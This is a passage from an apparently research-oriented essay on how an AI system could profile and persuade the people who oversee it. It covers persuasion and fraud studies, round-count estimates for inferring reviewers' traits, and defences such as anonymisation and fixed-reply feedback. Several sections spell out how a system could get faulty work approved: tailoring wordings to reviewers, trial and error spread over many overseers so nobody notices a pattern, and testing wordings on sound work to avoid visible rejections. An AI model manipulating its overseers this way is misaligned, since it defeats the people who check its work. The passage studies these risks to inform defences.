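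The researchers had instructed the models to persuade by providing information. The models wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between the groups. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the models made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limited models could still adapt their arguments to what each person wrote, though short replies leave less room for that. Adaptation may therefore have helped a little, but the volume of information explains the results well without it.

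Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether 14 characteristics of the participants, including demographic, political and psychological ones, changed the size of the AI's advantage over humans. Two did so significantly, and both concerned the issue itself. The advantage was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed to the policy and 3.7 among those who were fairly favourable, who may have had less room to move. It was 7.0 points among people who knew little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Because these tests compare AI with human persuaders, they don't show whether a different message from the same AI would have worked better on a particular kind of person.

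Persuading people covertly over a long period doesn't seem to help much either. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three chatbots. One covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, that chatbot had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved it by 21 points.

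The covert chatbot had useful personal information, namely which side of the issue each person was on. But people don't often ask a chatbot about economic policy, so a chatbot that waits for the subject to come up may get few chances to use that information. An overseer talks with a system about the work it is trying to get approved, so the subject comes up every time. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla also find it reassuring that a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. That is less reassuring for overseers, because their job includes reading the system's case for its own work.

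Changing a chatbot's manner can affect how people feel about it without changing what they do. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people each talked about charity with one of eight chatbots, which differed in optimism, authority and use of emotion. People trusted the pessimistic chatbots less, but the chatbot's overall personality didn't affect donations. With about 45 people per chatbot, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, but it is another reason to be cautious about results based on how persuasive or trustworthy people say something is.

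### Personality and fraud

Fraud resembles failures of oversight more than advertising does, because the fraudster wants someone to approve a request they would refuse if they understood it. *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research as linking susceptibility to high agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism.

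One experiment simulated 1,350 conversations, 900 of them with an attacker who posed as a recruiter, journalist or funding agency. Language models played both the attackers and the victims. Attacks tended to succeed against agreeable victims, as expected. But they also succeeded against highly conscientious ones when the attacker seemed official, which is the opposite of what research on careless online behaviour would suggest.

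Both findings about conscientiousness could be true, because the trait may protect against one kind of deception and increase the risk from another. A careful person may notice a suspicious link but also feel obliged to comply with what looks like a legitimate rule. The simulation can't establish this for people, though. The researchers gave each simulated victim a written description of its personality, and the results may only reflect how the language models' training text describes such people.

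Effect sizes from simulated victims can't be applied to an overseer, but we can calculate how large an effect would have to be to matter. Suppose reviewers approve 20% of faulty work, and a personality trait correlates at 0.2 with their underlying tendency to do so. The tenth of reviewers who score highest on the trait would approve about 31%, which is a useful difference for a system that can choose its reviewer. If the system has to infer the trait from conversation, and its estimates correlate at 0.44 with the actual trait, the reviewers it picks would approve about 25%. A real link between a trait and phishing can therefore be of little use to a system that can't measure the trait well.

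### How overseers differ from the people in these studies

**Training.** An overseer usually knows that the system may be wrong and that their job is to catch its mistakes, but it isn't clear how much a warning helps. The advertising experiments found no significant effect from telling people that an AI had tailored the adverts. But *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that brief instruction offers some protection. Learning how AI persuasion works may be more useful than being told where a message came from.

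**Specialised decisions.** Someone who discusses government policy for 14 minutes has little chance to check 37 claims. Participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues were very poor at spotting false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with the feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. A programmer who doubts a claim about some code can often run the code, but this protects them only if they do it. Some oversight tasks, such as judging whether a research plan is sensible, have no quick test.

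People's opinions don't reliably predict their decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Discussing it with ChatGPT or another person didn't change their choices. But when Hackenburg and colleagues instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children, people gave an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus, compared with an extra 7 pence when professional canvassers made the appeal. This second experiment involved a much smaller sum and an AI that was trying to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated. A study of opinions may therefore misidentify the messages and traits that predict what an overseer approves.

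Most persuasion fades with time. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The fading matters a great deal for an election but hardly at all for an overseer, who may approve work within minutes of reading the argument for it.

A procedure, such as a rule that code must pass certain tests before release, leaves less room for persuasion. Procedures protect best when the organisation sets them and the overseer can look them up. If overseers rely on the system's own account of what a procedure requires, conscientious ones might be easier to mislead than careless ones.

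Suppose two people at the second invented company must independently approve each piece of work. If both are trusting, wording A gets faulty work past them 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). If one is trusting and one is wary, either wording succeeds only 24% of the time, because neither works well on both people. A mixed pair loses this advantage if the system can write to each person separately.

The participants in the persuasion experiments were talking to strangers, whereas an overseer may work with the same system for months and come to trust it because it is usually right. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people can be unusually persuasive to those they already know, but there is no evidence yet on whether this applies to AI systems and their overseers.

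Williams and colleagues point out that overseers also differ from the paid annotators who rate a model's answers during training. A model normally has no information about which annotator will rate an answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. If annotators converse with the model, as overseers do, the conversation reveals something about them, and the model could learn tricks that work on particular kinds of annotators.

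### Choosing traits to test

The evidence supports some traits much better than others, as this table shows.

| Feature of the person | Does it change which message or behaviour works? | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Openness and extraversion | Yes, for adverts | Mostly ratings, and small gains over generic adverts |
| Conscientiousness | Sometimes, for adverts | Fraud research points in both directions |
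| Agreeableness | No sign of it | May increase susceptibility to every message |
| Moral values | Yes, for three of five values in climate speeches | Participants compared speeches instead of making a real decision |
| Demographic data | Unclear | Interval in the debate study includes no effect |
| Any feature that predicts rewards | Yes, after training | Simulated users only |

These studies didn't measure the features most likely to matter for oversight: which kinds of error a reviewer tends to miss, how closely they read towards the end of a long session, and what usually convinces them to approve something. Unlike extraversion, these features relate directly to the reviewer's decision. They also involve an interaction almost by definition, since a reviewer who checks the statistics but skims the code is more likely to miss faulty code than faulty statistics.

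An overseer should be willing to change their mind after a good explanation, so not every effect on them is a failure. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. A test should therefore include both sound and faulty work and count approvals of each separately. A message that raises approval of sound work helps oversight, but one that raises approval of faulty work weakens it, even if every sentence in the message is true.

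To test whether a trait could be exploited, researchers could randomly give reviewers work with either a generic message or one tailored to a particular value of the trait. They would then compare the effect on reviewers who have that value and reviewers who don't, for four groups in total. The generic message needs to be written as carefully as the tailored one, or researchers will mistake the effect of better writing for the effect of tailoring.

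Detecting an interaction takes a lot of data because it is a difference between two differences. Each of the four groups needs roughly 32 × p × (1 − p) / d² independent decisions, where p is the approval rate and d is now the size of the interaction. That is twice as many per group as the earlier formula gives for comparing two conditions. If reviewers approve 20% of faulty work and tailoring raises that rate by ten percentage points more for one kind of reviewer than for the other, the test needs about 510 decisions per group, or just over 2,000 in total.

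Decisions by the same person aren't independent, so the test also needs many reviewers. A team of 16 can't tell whether conscientious people in general respond differently, however many decisions its members make. It can still use the swapped-history test described earlier to find out whether its own system treats conscientious people differently.

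## Calculating how many rounds are needed

No published study seems to have measured how many rounds a model needs to infer a trait of its overseer. Most studies of ordinary users measured accuracy at only one conversation length, and the few that compared lengths used old chat histories or interviews. The round counts and conversions to bits below are therefore calculations from published results, and nobody has checked them on people doing oversight.

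### The minimum number of rounds

The simplest calculation gives a lower bound:

rounds needed ≥ bits needed / bits gained per round

Picking one reviewer from a team of 16 takes four bits, so a model that asks ideal yes/no questions needs at least four rounds. A free-text reply can provide more than one bit, for example if it names a city, but most replies about work provide far less.

To use published results in this formula, you have to convert accuracy to bits. Suppose a trait has K equally likely values, the model's guess is right with probability a, and its mistakes fall evenly on the other values. The guess then provides

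log₂ K + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂ ((1 − a) / (K − 1)) bits

GPT-4 correctly guessed the sex of 97.8% of the Reddit users whose sex Staab and colleagues could identify. If half of those users were men, each guess provides an average of 0.85 bits of information out of a possible 1. The other 0.15 bits are lost because nobody knows in advance which guesses are wrong. GPT-4's accuracy for location was 86.2%, which would provide 2.0 bits if there were only eight equally likely cities to choose from.

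Information, measured in bits, falls much faster than accuracy. The hidden profiler that talked to simulated users identified the user's sex correctly 67.9% of the time, which provides only 0.09 bits of information. Dropping from 98% to 68% accuracy removes almost nine-tenths of the information.

When the groups are unequal, the calculation needs the number of right and wrong guesses for each group. About two-thirds of the people Zaman and Garimella studied were men, so the uncertainty about each person's sex was 0.93 bits before the model read anything. After it read their whole ChatGPT histories, 0.76 bits remained on average, so the histories provided 0.17 bits. That is a fifth of the Reddit figure, even though the histories were much longer. The Reddit figure leaves out everyone whose sex a human reader couldn't work out, so 0.17 is the better estimate for a person chosen at random.

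For personality scores, the earlier formula, −½ log₂(1 − r²), gave 0.16 bits per trait for the chatbot that secretly assessed people in Peters and colleagues' study. The chatbot took 15 rounds, so each round provided an average of about 0.01 bits per trait.

A reasonable target is r = 0.7. At that level, the model's scores explain half of the variation between people and place 75% of people on the correct side of the median. Reaching this target takes 0.49 bits of information, and dividing that by the chatbot's rate in bits per round gives a minimum of 46 rounds. The true number would be higher if later replies partly repeat information from earlier ones.

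### How the correlation grows

To estimate the number of rounds, you need an assumption about how evidence accumulates. The most convenient assumption is that every round adds the same amount of new evidence.

Suppose each reply gives the model a reading of the trait, equal to the true value plus a random error, and the errors in different replies are unrelated. Measure the trait in units that make its variance 1, and let the error in one reply have a variance of 1/s. A larger s means more evidence per round. Averaging n replies reduces the variance of the error to 1/(ns). The squared correlation is the trait's share of the total variance:

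r² = 1 / (1 + 1/(ns)) = ns / (1 + ns)

Turned round, this gives the number of rounds needed to reach a chosen correlation:

n = r² / ((1 − r²) × s)

The assessing chatbot's r of 0.443 means that ns was 0.196/0.804, or 0.244, after 15 rounds, so s was 0.244/15, or 0.0163. Reaching r = 0.7 requires an ns of 0.49/0.51, or 0.961, which takes 0.961/0.0163, or about 59 rounds. The same calculation for the other two chatbots in the experiment gives the rest of this table.

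| Target correlation | Chatbot told to assess personality | Chatbot told to get acquainted | Ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 rounds | 100 rounds | 360 rounds |
| 0.6 | 35 | 169 | 608 |
| 0.7 | 59 | 289 | 1,040 |
| 0.8 | 109 | 534 | 1,920 |

An overseer who sends the system 20 messages every working day would reach 59 rounds in three days, 289 in about three weeks and 1,040 in about ten weeks.

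The columns differ so much because the evidence per round depends on the square of the correlation. The assessing chatbot's correlation was almost four times the assistant's, so each round gave the chatbot about 18 times as much evidence. Whether a system is trying to learn about its overseer therefore matters more than whether they have worked together for a week or a month.

These estimates are uncertain, especially for the assistant. Its average correlation was 0.117, with a margin of error of about 0.065 if the ten correlations behind it are treated as independent. Reaching r = 0.7 could therefore take anywhere from about 420 to 5,300 rounds. For the assessing chatbot, the range is only about 45 to 80.

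The number of rounds needed also varies widely between traits, which the averages don't show. With the assessing chatbot, neuroticism would take 33 rounds to reach 0.7 and conscientiousness about 103. With the assistant, agreeableness would take about 360 rounds and conscientiousness more than 15,000, which in effect means the experiment detected no sign of conscientiousness in those chats.

Errors in the questionnaire have less effect on the number of rounds needed. If its reliability is 0.85, the estimate changes from 59 rounds to 48 for a correlation of 0.7 with the trait itself, or to 68 for a correlation of 0.7 with people's questionnaire scores.

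### Testing the formula against longer conversations

Peters and colleagues expected longer or repeated conversations to give better inferences, and the formula estimates how much better. The results from Matšenas and colleagues suggest that these estimates are too high. Their participants each had 20 chats of up to ten messages, so each completed between 20 and 200 rounds. With the assessing chatbot's evidence per round, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.50 after 20 rounds, 0.79 after 100 and 0.87 after 200. The observed correlation averaged 0.46 across the five traits.

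With only 33 people, that average has a margin of error of about 0.13 either way, so 0.50 is well within the range and 0.79 is far outside it. Either people sent little more than one message per chat, or the evidence didn't accumulate at a constant rate. If anything, these chats should have been more revealing than those with GPT-4, because they used a newer model and prepared questions about each trait.

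The same pattern is clearer in interviews, where the formula worked for a while and then failed. Under the formula, a correlation of 0.06 after 100 tokens (words or parts of words) should grow to 0.19 after 1,000. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), the best two traits did slightly better than that. Tripling the text should then have raised the highest correlation from 0.22 to 0.36, but the full interviews brought no improvement.

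Accuracy in inferring sex levels off even earlier. The model used by Zaman and Garimella correctly identified the sex of 74.9% of people from the first quarter of their histories. If each of the other three quarters had added as much independent evidence, the typical error in the model's estimates would have halved, and it would have been right for about 89% of people. With the full histories, it was right for 76.1%.

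Two things could make the correlation level off. One is that people repeat themselves. Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, looked for nine kinds of detail in people's requests to chatbots, such as a budget, a location or a deadline. Only 19.4% of follow-up messages in a commercial collection and 21.2% in a public one added a kind that hadn't come up earlier in the conversation. These details describe the request rather than the person's traits, and the simple word rules used to find them will have missed some. But an overseer's fifth message about the same bug probably reveals less about them than the first.

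The other cause is that the model may keep making the same mistake. If it takes a busy week as a sign of a sociable person, ten more messages about that week will only make it more confident. In the formula, this is an error of variance c that doesn't shrink as the replies accumulate:

r² = 1 / (1 + c + 1/(ns))

r can't exceed 1/√(1 + c), however large n becomes. If this ceiling is 0.60, an assessing chatbot that reaches 0.443 after 15 rounds would need 28 rounds in total to reach 0.50 and 66 to reach 0.55, and it would never reach 0.70. A ceiling like this would fit the results from Matšenas and colleagues much better than steady growth does, but a sample of 33 people can't establish where the ceiling is.

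AI systems still misjudge people after reading much longer histories. Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) released *RealCompanion*, the conversations of ten people who talked to an AI companion for up to 120 days. The longest history had 12,627 messages from both sides, or about 6,300 rounds. Three AI systems read each person's full history and wrote a description of them. All three reached an F1 of 0.71, but they also attributed more to people than those people had revealed. Models also wrote the reference descriptions, which people audited, so the score doesn't show how closely the systems' descriptions would match the results of a personality questionnaire.

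Predictions from ordinary ChatGPT histories also seem to be less accurate than the formula implies. The people studied by Cögendez and colleagues had about 93 chats each, so at least 93 rounds. At the assistant's rate of evidence, that many rounds would give a correlation of at least 0.28, enough to put about 41% of people in the correct third on each trait, instead of the 33% expected by chance. The researchers found better-than-chance accuracy for only some combinations of trait and topic, but their classifier was a small model from 2019 and may have missed a lot.

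### Traits, decisions and newer models

A system can also score someone precisely and still predict their choices badly. *VISTA* (2026) compares ways of predicting how people will answer survey questions about their values. A standard adaptive test, which places each person on one scale, stopped after an average of 6.7 questions because its estimate of the score was precise enough. By then, its predictions of the person's other answers had improved only 31.2% as much as they would have with the person's full set of responses. Seven rounds might therefore be enough to place an overseer on a scale from cautious to adventurous, but not to predict whether they will approve a particular change.

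After a long conversation, adapting follow-up questions to a person's earlier answers may not help much. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), 26 people answered both fixed and adaptive follow-up questions. A model predicted their answers to other questions with an accuracy of 0.394 from the fixed follow-ups and 0.402 from the adaptive ones. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.028 to 0.042, so a large benefit from adapting the questions is unlikely in that setting, though a small one is possible.

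*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), since updated with newer models, provides a partial test of whether today's models need far fewer rounds than GPT-4 did in early 2024. It measures how far simulated people's Big Five scores are from those of the real people they imitate. When the models were given an interview, the average error was 0.665 for GPT-4o and 0.566 for Claude Opus 5.5, a reduction of 15%.

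But Opus 5.5 was already more accurate before the interview, because it could better predict how people tend to answer. With only demographic details or a short description of the person, it had an error of 0.62 to 0.65, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for GPT-4o. The interview helped both models about equally, reducing the error by 0.06 to 0.08 for Opus 5.5 and by 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

A model's error can also shrink because it stops rating everyone too low, which doesn't help it tell people apart. On this evidence, a newer model wouldn't cut the 59 rounds to ten just by reading replies better. It might ask better questions, but the comparison didn't test that. Repeating the experiment by Peters and colleagues with a current model, and scoring the transcript after every round, would replace much of this guesswork with measurements.

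### Trial and error without a profile

A system doesn't need to know anything about an overseer's personality to find out what works on them. It can try two approaches and count the approvals. If the two succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the number of trials of each that it takes to tell them apart is about

1.645² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, meaning that if the approaches were equally good, the one being tested would lead by that much only 5% of the time. Distinguishing a 70% success rate from a 50% one takes about 31 trials of each approach, or 62 requests. Distinguishing 55% from 50% takes about 540 of each, or 1,080 requests. With these numbers of trials, the better approach still has only a 50% chance of leading by enough. Raising that chance to 80% takes 71 trials of each approach in the first case and 1,230 in the second.

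One request can take several rounds. If the overseer and the system usually exchange five messages before a decision, 62 requests take 310 rounds.

A system can gain an advantage before it reaches 95% confidence, however. At the second invented company described earlier, either wording gets 50% of faulty work approved on average, while choosing the right wording for each reviewer gets 60% approved. A profile with a correlation of 0.7, which takes 59 rounds of directed questions under the steady-growth formula, would raise approval to about 55%. A system that instead tried each wording ten times on the same reviewer, then kept the one that did better, would choose correctly about 82% of the time and raise approval to about 56%.

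In this example, 20 trials provide slightly more information about what the system should write than 59 rounds of personality questions do, because the trials measure this directly and personality is only indirect evidence of it.

Trial and error has a serious drawback for the system, because the reviewer sees the failures. In those 20 trials, the reviewer would have rejected about ten pieces of faulty work, and most reviewers would have become suspicious well before the tenth. Fifty-nine rounds of friendly questions would not leave a record of rejected work. A system could avoid most of the rejections by testing its wordings on sound work, provided that the same wordings also persuade the reviewer to approve faulty work.

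The system also has to receive the result of each request and store it. A model that keeps no memory between conversations can't compare this week's approvals with last week's unless its developers later train it on them.

### What shortens the count

The model may need no rounds if it recognises the person, for example from the overseer's email address in its context. It then starts with whatever evidence its training data or stored messages contain about that person.

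Memory lets a system combine evidence from separate conversations. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) built a system that drew inferences from up to 100 of a person's recent ChatGPT conversations, using up to four of the person's messages from each. Such a system could have up to 400 messages to draw on before a new conversation begins. At the assistant's rate of evidence, 400 rounds would give a correlation of 0.52. Some heavy users have thousands of conversations, so a system that keeps everything could reach the 1,040 rounds needed for a correlation of 0.7.

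**Pooling over many overseers** greatly reduces the number of trials needed per person. The 1,080 requests needed to tell 55% from 50% come to about 11 each when spread over 100 overseers, few enough that nobody would notice a pattern. This finds the approach that works best on people in general. In the earlier example of a ten-point interaction, learning which approach suits which kind of person would take about 2,000 decisions, or 20 per overseer. After that, the system would only have to work out which kind of person a new overseer is.

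Long replies contain more evidence than short ones, so the formula gives a smaller number of rounds for them. If a detailed code review reveals as much about its writer as five ordinary chat messages, the number needed falls from 1,040 to 208.

**Personal topics** can reveal a lot in a single conversation. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that a model found an average of nine attributes in each of 240 invented conversations and got 76.5% of them right on its first guess. Overseers rarely discuss their mental health with the system they are checking, but if one mentions a bad night's sleep or a sick child, the conversation no longer counts as ordinary assistant use.

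Better questions help when people answer truthfully. In *TestAgent* (Yu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), a language model ran adaptive tests and got more accurate results than the best earlier methods with 20% fewer questions. The same saving would cut 59 rounds to 47, which is a small change compared with the effect of asking about personality at all.

### What lengthens it

False answers increase the number of questions the system needs. Identifying one of 16 team members takes at least four questions if every answer is true, about eight if a tenth of the answers are false, and 34 if 30% are false. Guarded answers also add rounds. In the growth formula, a person who reveals half as much evidence in each reply doubles the number of rounds.

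**Learning more about a person** also takes more rounds. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), a model had up to ten turns to discover one to three hidden preferences of a simulated user, who always answered truthfully. As the number of preferences rose, the models generally took more turns and succeeded less often. A profile of everything that affects an overseer's judgement would contain many more than three items.

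**Traits that change** limit how accurate the system's estimates can ever become. The Big Five are fairly stable over years, but an overseer's trust in a system may change within weeks. Suppose trust drifts enough that its current value correlates only 0.5 with its value 69 rounds ago. The estimates of an assessing chatbot that gained the usual amount of evidence per round could then never correlate above 0.59 with the overseer's current trust, because old replies would go out of date as fast as new ones arrived. For an ordinary assistant, the limit would be 0.21.

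This partly protects the features that matter most for oversight, such as how carefully someone is reading today. But changes that follow a schedule are easy to learn. If a reviewer is always careless late on Friday afternoon, a system with access to the time can learn this from a few weeks of approvals.

### Estimates by trait and assumption

The rows for the ordinary assistant most closely match an overseer who talks only about work to a system that isn't trying to profile them. Their estimates are probably too low for this case, because they were calculated as if the evidence never levels off. They are too high if the system can recognise the overseer or has stored months of earlier messages. The row on sex converts the first 5% of an average donated ChatGPT history into messages.

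| What the system is trying to learn | Assumption | Calculated number |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 16 team members is writing | The account name is visible | 0 rounds |
| Which of 16 team members is writing | Ideal yes/no questions, truthful answers | At least 4 rounds |
| Which of 16 team members is writing | The same questions, 30% of answers false | At least 34 rounds |
| Sex, about 73% right | Ordinary chatbot use, in a group that is 66% men | About 50 rounds, with little improvement later |
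| A personality trait, r = 0.5 | Assessing chatbot, steady evidence | 20 rounds |
| A personality trait, r = 0.5 | Ordinary assistant, steady evidence | 360 rounds |
| A personality trait, r = 0.7 | Assessing chatbot, steady evidence | 59 rounds |
| A personality trait, r = 0.7 | Chatbot getting acquainted, steady evidence | 289 rounds |
| A personality trait, r = 0.7 | Ordinary assistant, steady evidence | 1,040 rounds |
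| A personality trait, r = 0.7 | Any chatbot whose correlation levels off at 0.60 | Never |
| Trust that drifts over about 70 rounds, r = 0.7 | Assessing chatbot | Never |
| Which of two approaches works better | Success rates of 70% and 50% | 62 requests |
| Which of two approaches works better | Success rates of 55% and 50% | 1,080 requests |
| Which of two approaches works better | The same rates, pooled over 100 overseers | 11 requests each |

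## Reducing what a model learns about its overseers

Developers can reduce what each reply reveals about an overseer by editing it before the model receives it, or by limiting what overseers can send. They can also keep one person's messages from accumulating in one place. Researchers have tested editing quite thoroughly, but on forum posts, reviews and court judgments rather than overseers' messages. The effects of the other measures have to be calculated.

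### Removing names and places

The usual approach is to use software to blank out names, places and dates. Staab and colleagues ran a commercial Microsoft tool over their dataset of Reddit comments, removing every location, organisation, event, date, age, number and sum of money it detected, along with words for people such as "husband". GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%, which is still high given that the tool had removed the locations it detected.

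The tool helped most at hardness 1, where people had stated the fact outright. GPT-4's accuracy across five attributes fell by 41 percentage points there, compared with 19 at hardness 2 and 14 at hardness 3. It fell by 32 points at hardness 4, where the clue is often the name of a local event, which software can recognise. At hardness 5 it fell by 8 points, which is one answer out of 13.

Redaction tools miss indirect clues because the text contains no explicit identifier to blank out. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who walked over to see the "left shark" live after their final exams. The left shark was a dancer in the 2015 Super Bowl half-time show in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer was living there. A redaction tool would probably also leave "can you redo the colour scale this arvo" untouched, although the spelling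 and slang suggest that the writer is Australian.

The number of names deleted from a text is a poor guide to what a model can still infer from it. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that removed 99.7% of the direct identifiers, such as names, from 144 court judgments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still infer about two-thirds of the personal facts about the people in the judgments.

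### Rewriting by the overseer

Overseers could edit their own messages, but most people are bad at spotting which details reveal personal traits. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) showed 240 Americans four short comments each from SynthPAI. A model could infer one attribute from each comment, and participants rated how likely it was to infer each of eight attributes. They recognised the right one 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random ticking. Occupation was the hardest to recognise, at 21%.

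The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked the participants to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. They gave the same task to ChatGPT and to Rescriber, a tool that removes personal information from prompts.

| Who rewrote the comment | Share of rewrites that blocked the inference |
|---|---|
| Participants | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 50% |
| Rescriber, using placeholders | 24% |
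| Rescriber, using vaguer words | 12% |

Rescriber's scores leave out the 22% of comments in which it found nothing to change. There were only 32 comments, so its two scores represent about six and three successes. The participants' 28% is probably higher than people would achieve in everyday use, because the participants knew which attribute to hide. An overseer who doesn't realise that a message reveals their occupation has no reason to rewrite it.

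One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of the Residenz, a palace in Munich. ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace" but kept the monarch and the ornate halls, and the model still inferred the city. A participant replaced the name with "the local ghost story spot", changed "monarch" to "man" and removed the ornate halls, after which the model no longer inferred the city.

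Wang and colleagues sorted 124 of the rewrites by strategy. Paraphrasing was the most common and succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 63% for deleting the clue, 67% for making it more general and 71% for making it ambiguous. These rates are inflated because the researchers aimed to pick equal numbers of successes and failures. The ranking is more useful than the rates, and it suggests overseers should remove a clue instead of rewording it.

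### Rewriting by a model

A model that is good at inferring traits can also show an editor which words to change. In adversarial anonymisation, one model guesses the writer's attributes and explains its reasoning, and another edits the text to remove the clues behind those guesses. They repeat this until the guesses fail or they reach a set number of passes. In a later study, Staab and colleagues tried this on 426 Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 as the guesser, the editor and the final tester.

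| Treatment | GPT-4's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 86.7% |
| Microsoft's tool | 66.3% |
| Three passes of adversarial anonymisation | 45.3% |
| Five passes | 41.6% |

The guesses matter. When GPT-4 edited the text five times without them, accuracy stayed about ten points higher.

Fine detail disappeared much faster than broad facts. After three passes, GPT-4 could name the right city in 1.3% of cases but the right country in 46%. That would protect a forum user from a stalker, but it would do less for an overseer whose team is spread over several countries, because the country alone might identify them.

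Some of the remaining accuracy comes from stereotypes and base rates. If the editor removes every mention of a writer's sex but leaves a discussion of lipstick, a model will guess that the writer is a woman and will usually be right. An editor can't push accuracy below what a model would get by always guessing the most common answer, unless the edits make the text misleading.

The editing also loses meaning. Fifty people rated how well samples preserved the original meaning on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.79 after one pass, 0.73 after two and 0.67 after three. Microsoft's tool scored 0.47 because it replaces words with asterisks. The loss after three passes may be tolerable in a chat about football, but in a code review it could include the name of the function that needs fixing.

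The TRACE defence in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* gives the editor two more hints: the words that a small model attended to most while guessing, and a step-by-step account of how a guesser would reason. With GPT-3.5 as the editor, TRACE cut GPT-4o's accuracy on invented comments from 71% to 28%, while the earlier adversarial method cut it to 39%. With GPT-4o as the editor, the two methods were almost level on those comments, at 27% and 26%, though TRACE did better on SynthPAI. A stronger editor may therefore help as much as the extra hints. The hints also lowered the text quality of GPT-3.5's edits from 92 to 81 out of 100.

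TRACE cut Llama 2 13B's accuracy from 74% to 7% on location and from 79% to 53% on gender. If the two sexes were equally common, 53% is barely better than chance, and the information in each guess fell from 0.26 bits to 0.002. The researchers treat gender as a case where editing falls short, but income is a better example, since accuracy on it fell only from 51% to 41%.

The abstract's claim that accuracy falls below 5% depends on a different technique. The software adds a string of characters, chosen by trial and error to make the reading model refuse to answer, and leaves all the original clues in the text. This works when someone asks the model for a profile, but overseers are concerned about a model that forms its own impressions while doing something else.

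Editing a text to remove clues about the writer leaves much of their style in place. Ordinary polishing by a model removes some of it. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three models rewrite texts by people. The rewrites kept most of the content, but the complexity of the writing varied 21% to 50% less from text to text than in the originals. Classifiers trained on the original texts scored about six F1 points lower on the rewrites.

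The six-point drop removed much of the classifiers' advantage over random guessing, which was small to begin with. For gender, F1 fell from 0.694 to 0.623, compared with 0.495 for random guessing, so the classifiers lost more than a third of their advantage. For age group, they lost about 85% of it. The errors were also skewed, with the classifiers labeling more of the writers as older people, men and Democrats. A team that polished all its messages this way might look more uniform to a model than it is.

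In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) had a small model describe each writer's style, including tone, vocabulary, punctuation and sentence length, and then rewrite the text to hide it. A classifier's F1 score for identifying which of nine restaurant and shop reviewers wrote a text fell from 77 to 21 out of 100. Plain paraphrasing lowered it to 29, and asking for a neutral style without describing the writer lowered it to 23, so the description added little.

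When Khan and colleagues retrained the classifier on rewritten reviews, its score recovered to 35. The retrained score is the better guide for oversight, because a system that receives only rewritten messages will learn to recognise people from them. Desai and colleagues also report that AI rewriting gives only partial protection against models that recognise authors.

The length of a text and the number of people it mentions also affect how well anonymisation works. Oh and colleagues found that adversarial anonymisation with GPT-4.1 protected 87% of personal facts in short online texts but only 36% in the court judgments, which were about 15 times as long. Simply telling GPT-4.1 to redact a list of personal details protected 67% of the facts in the judgments. The adversarial method concentrates on one person, and with some editors it left everyone else in the judgment noticeably less protected.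 Overseers often quote their colleagues, so an editor needs instructions to protect those colleagues too.

The editor reads the original message, so it has to be separate from the model under oversight. *GRASP* (2026) trains a small model to guess traits and edit messages on the user's own machine, so the original isn't sent to an outside company. The overseer should still approve the edited version, because an edit can remove details the model needs. If "this is the bug from the Melbourne release in March" becomes "this resembles an earlier bug", the model learns less about the overseer but also can't look up the fix.

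### Limiting the reply

A stricter measure is to replace free-text feedback with fixed replies. An approve/reject reply carries at most one bit, and a choice among eight fixed comments carries at most three, because 2³ = 8. Replies carry the maximum only when all the options are equally likely. For example, a reviewer who approves 80% of the work sends 0.72 bits per decision.

| What the model receives for 100 pieces of work | Maximum information |
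|---|---|
| One of eight fixed comments on each | 300 bits |
| Approve or reject on each | 100 bits |
| Approve or reject on each, 80% approved | 72 bits |
| Only the total number approved | 6.7 bits |

Even 72 bits is more than twice the 33 needed to pick one person out of 8 billion. But most of those bits concern the work. If a program crashes whenever anyone runs it, every competent reviewer rejects it, and the model learns about the program and nothing about the reviewer. The part that concerns the overseer is

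information about the overseer = H(reply | work) − H(reply | work, overseer)

This is the earlier formula for expected information gain, with the reviewer as the trait and the quality of the work already known.

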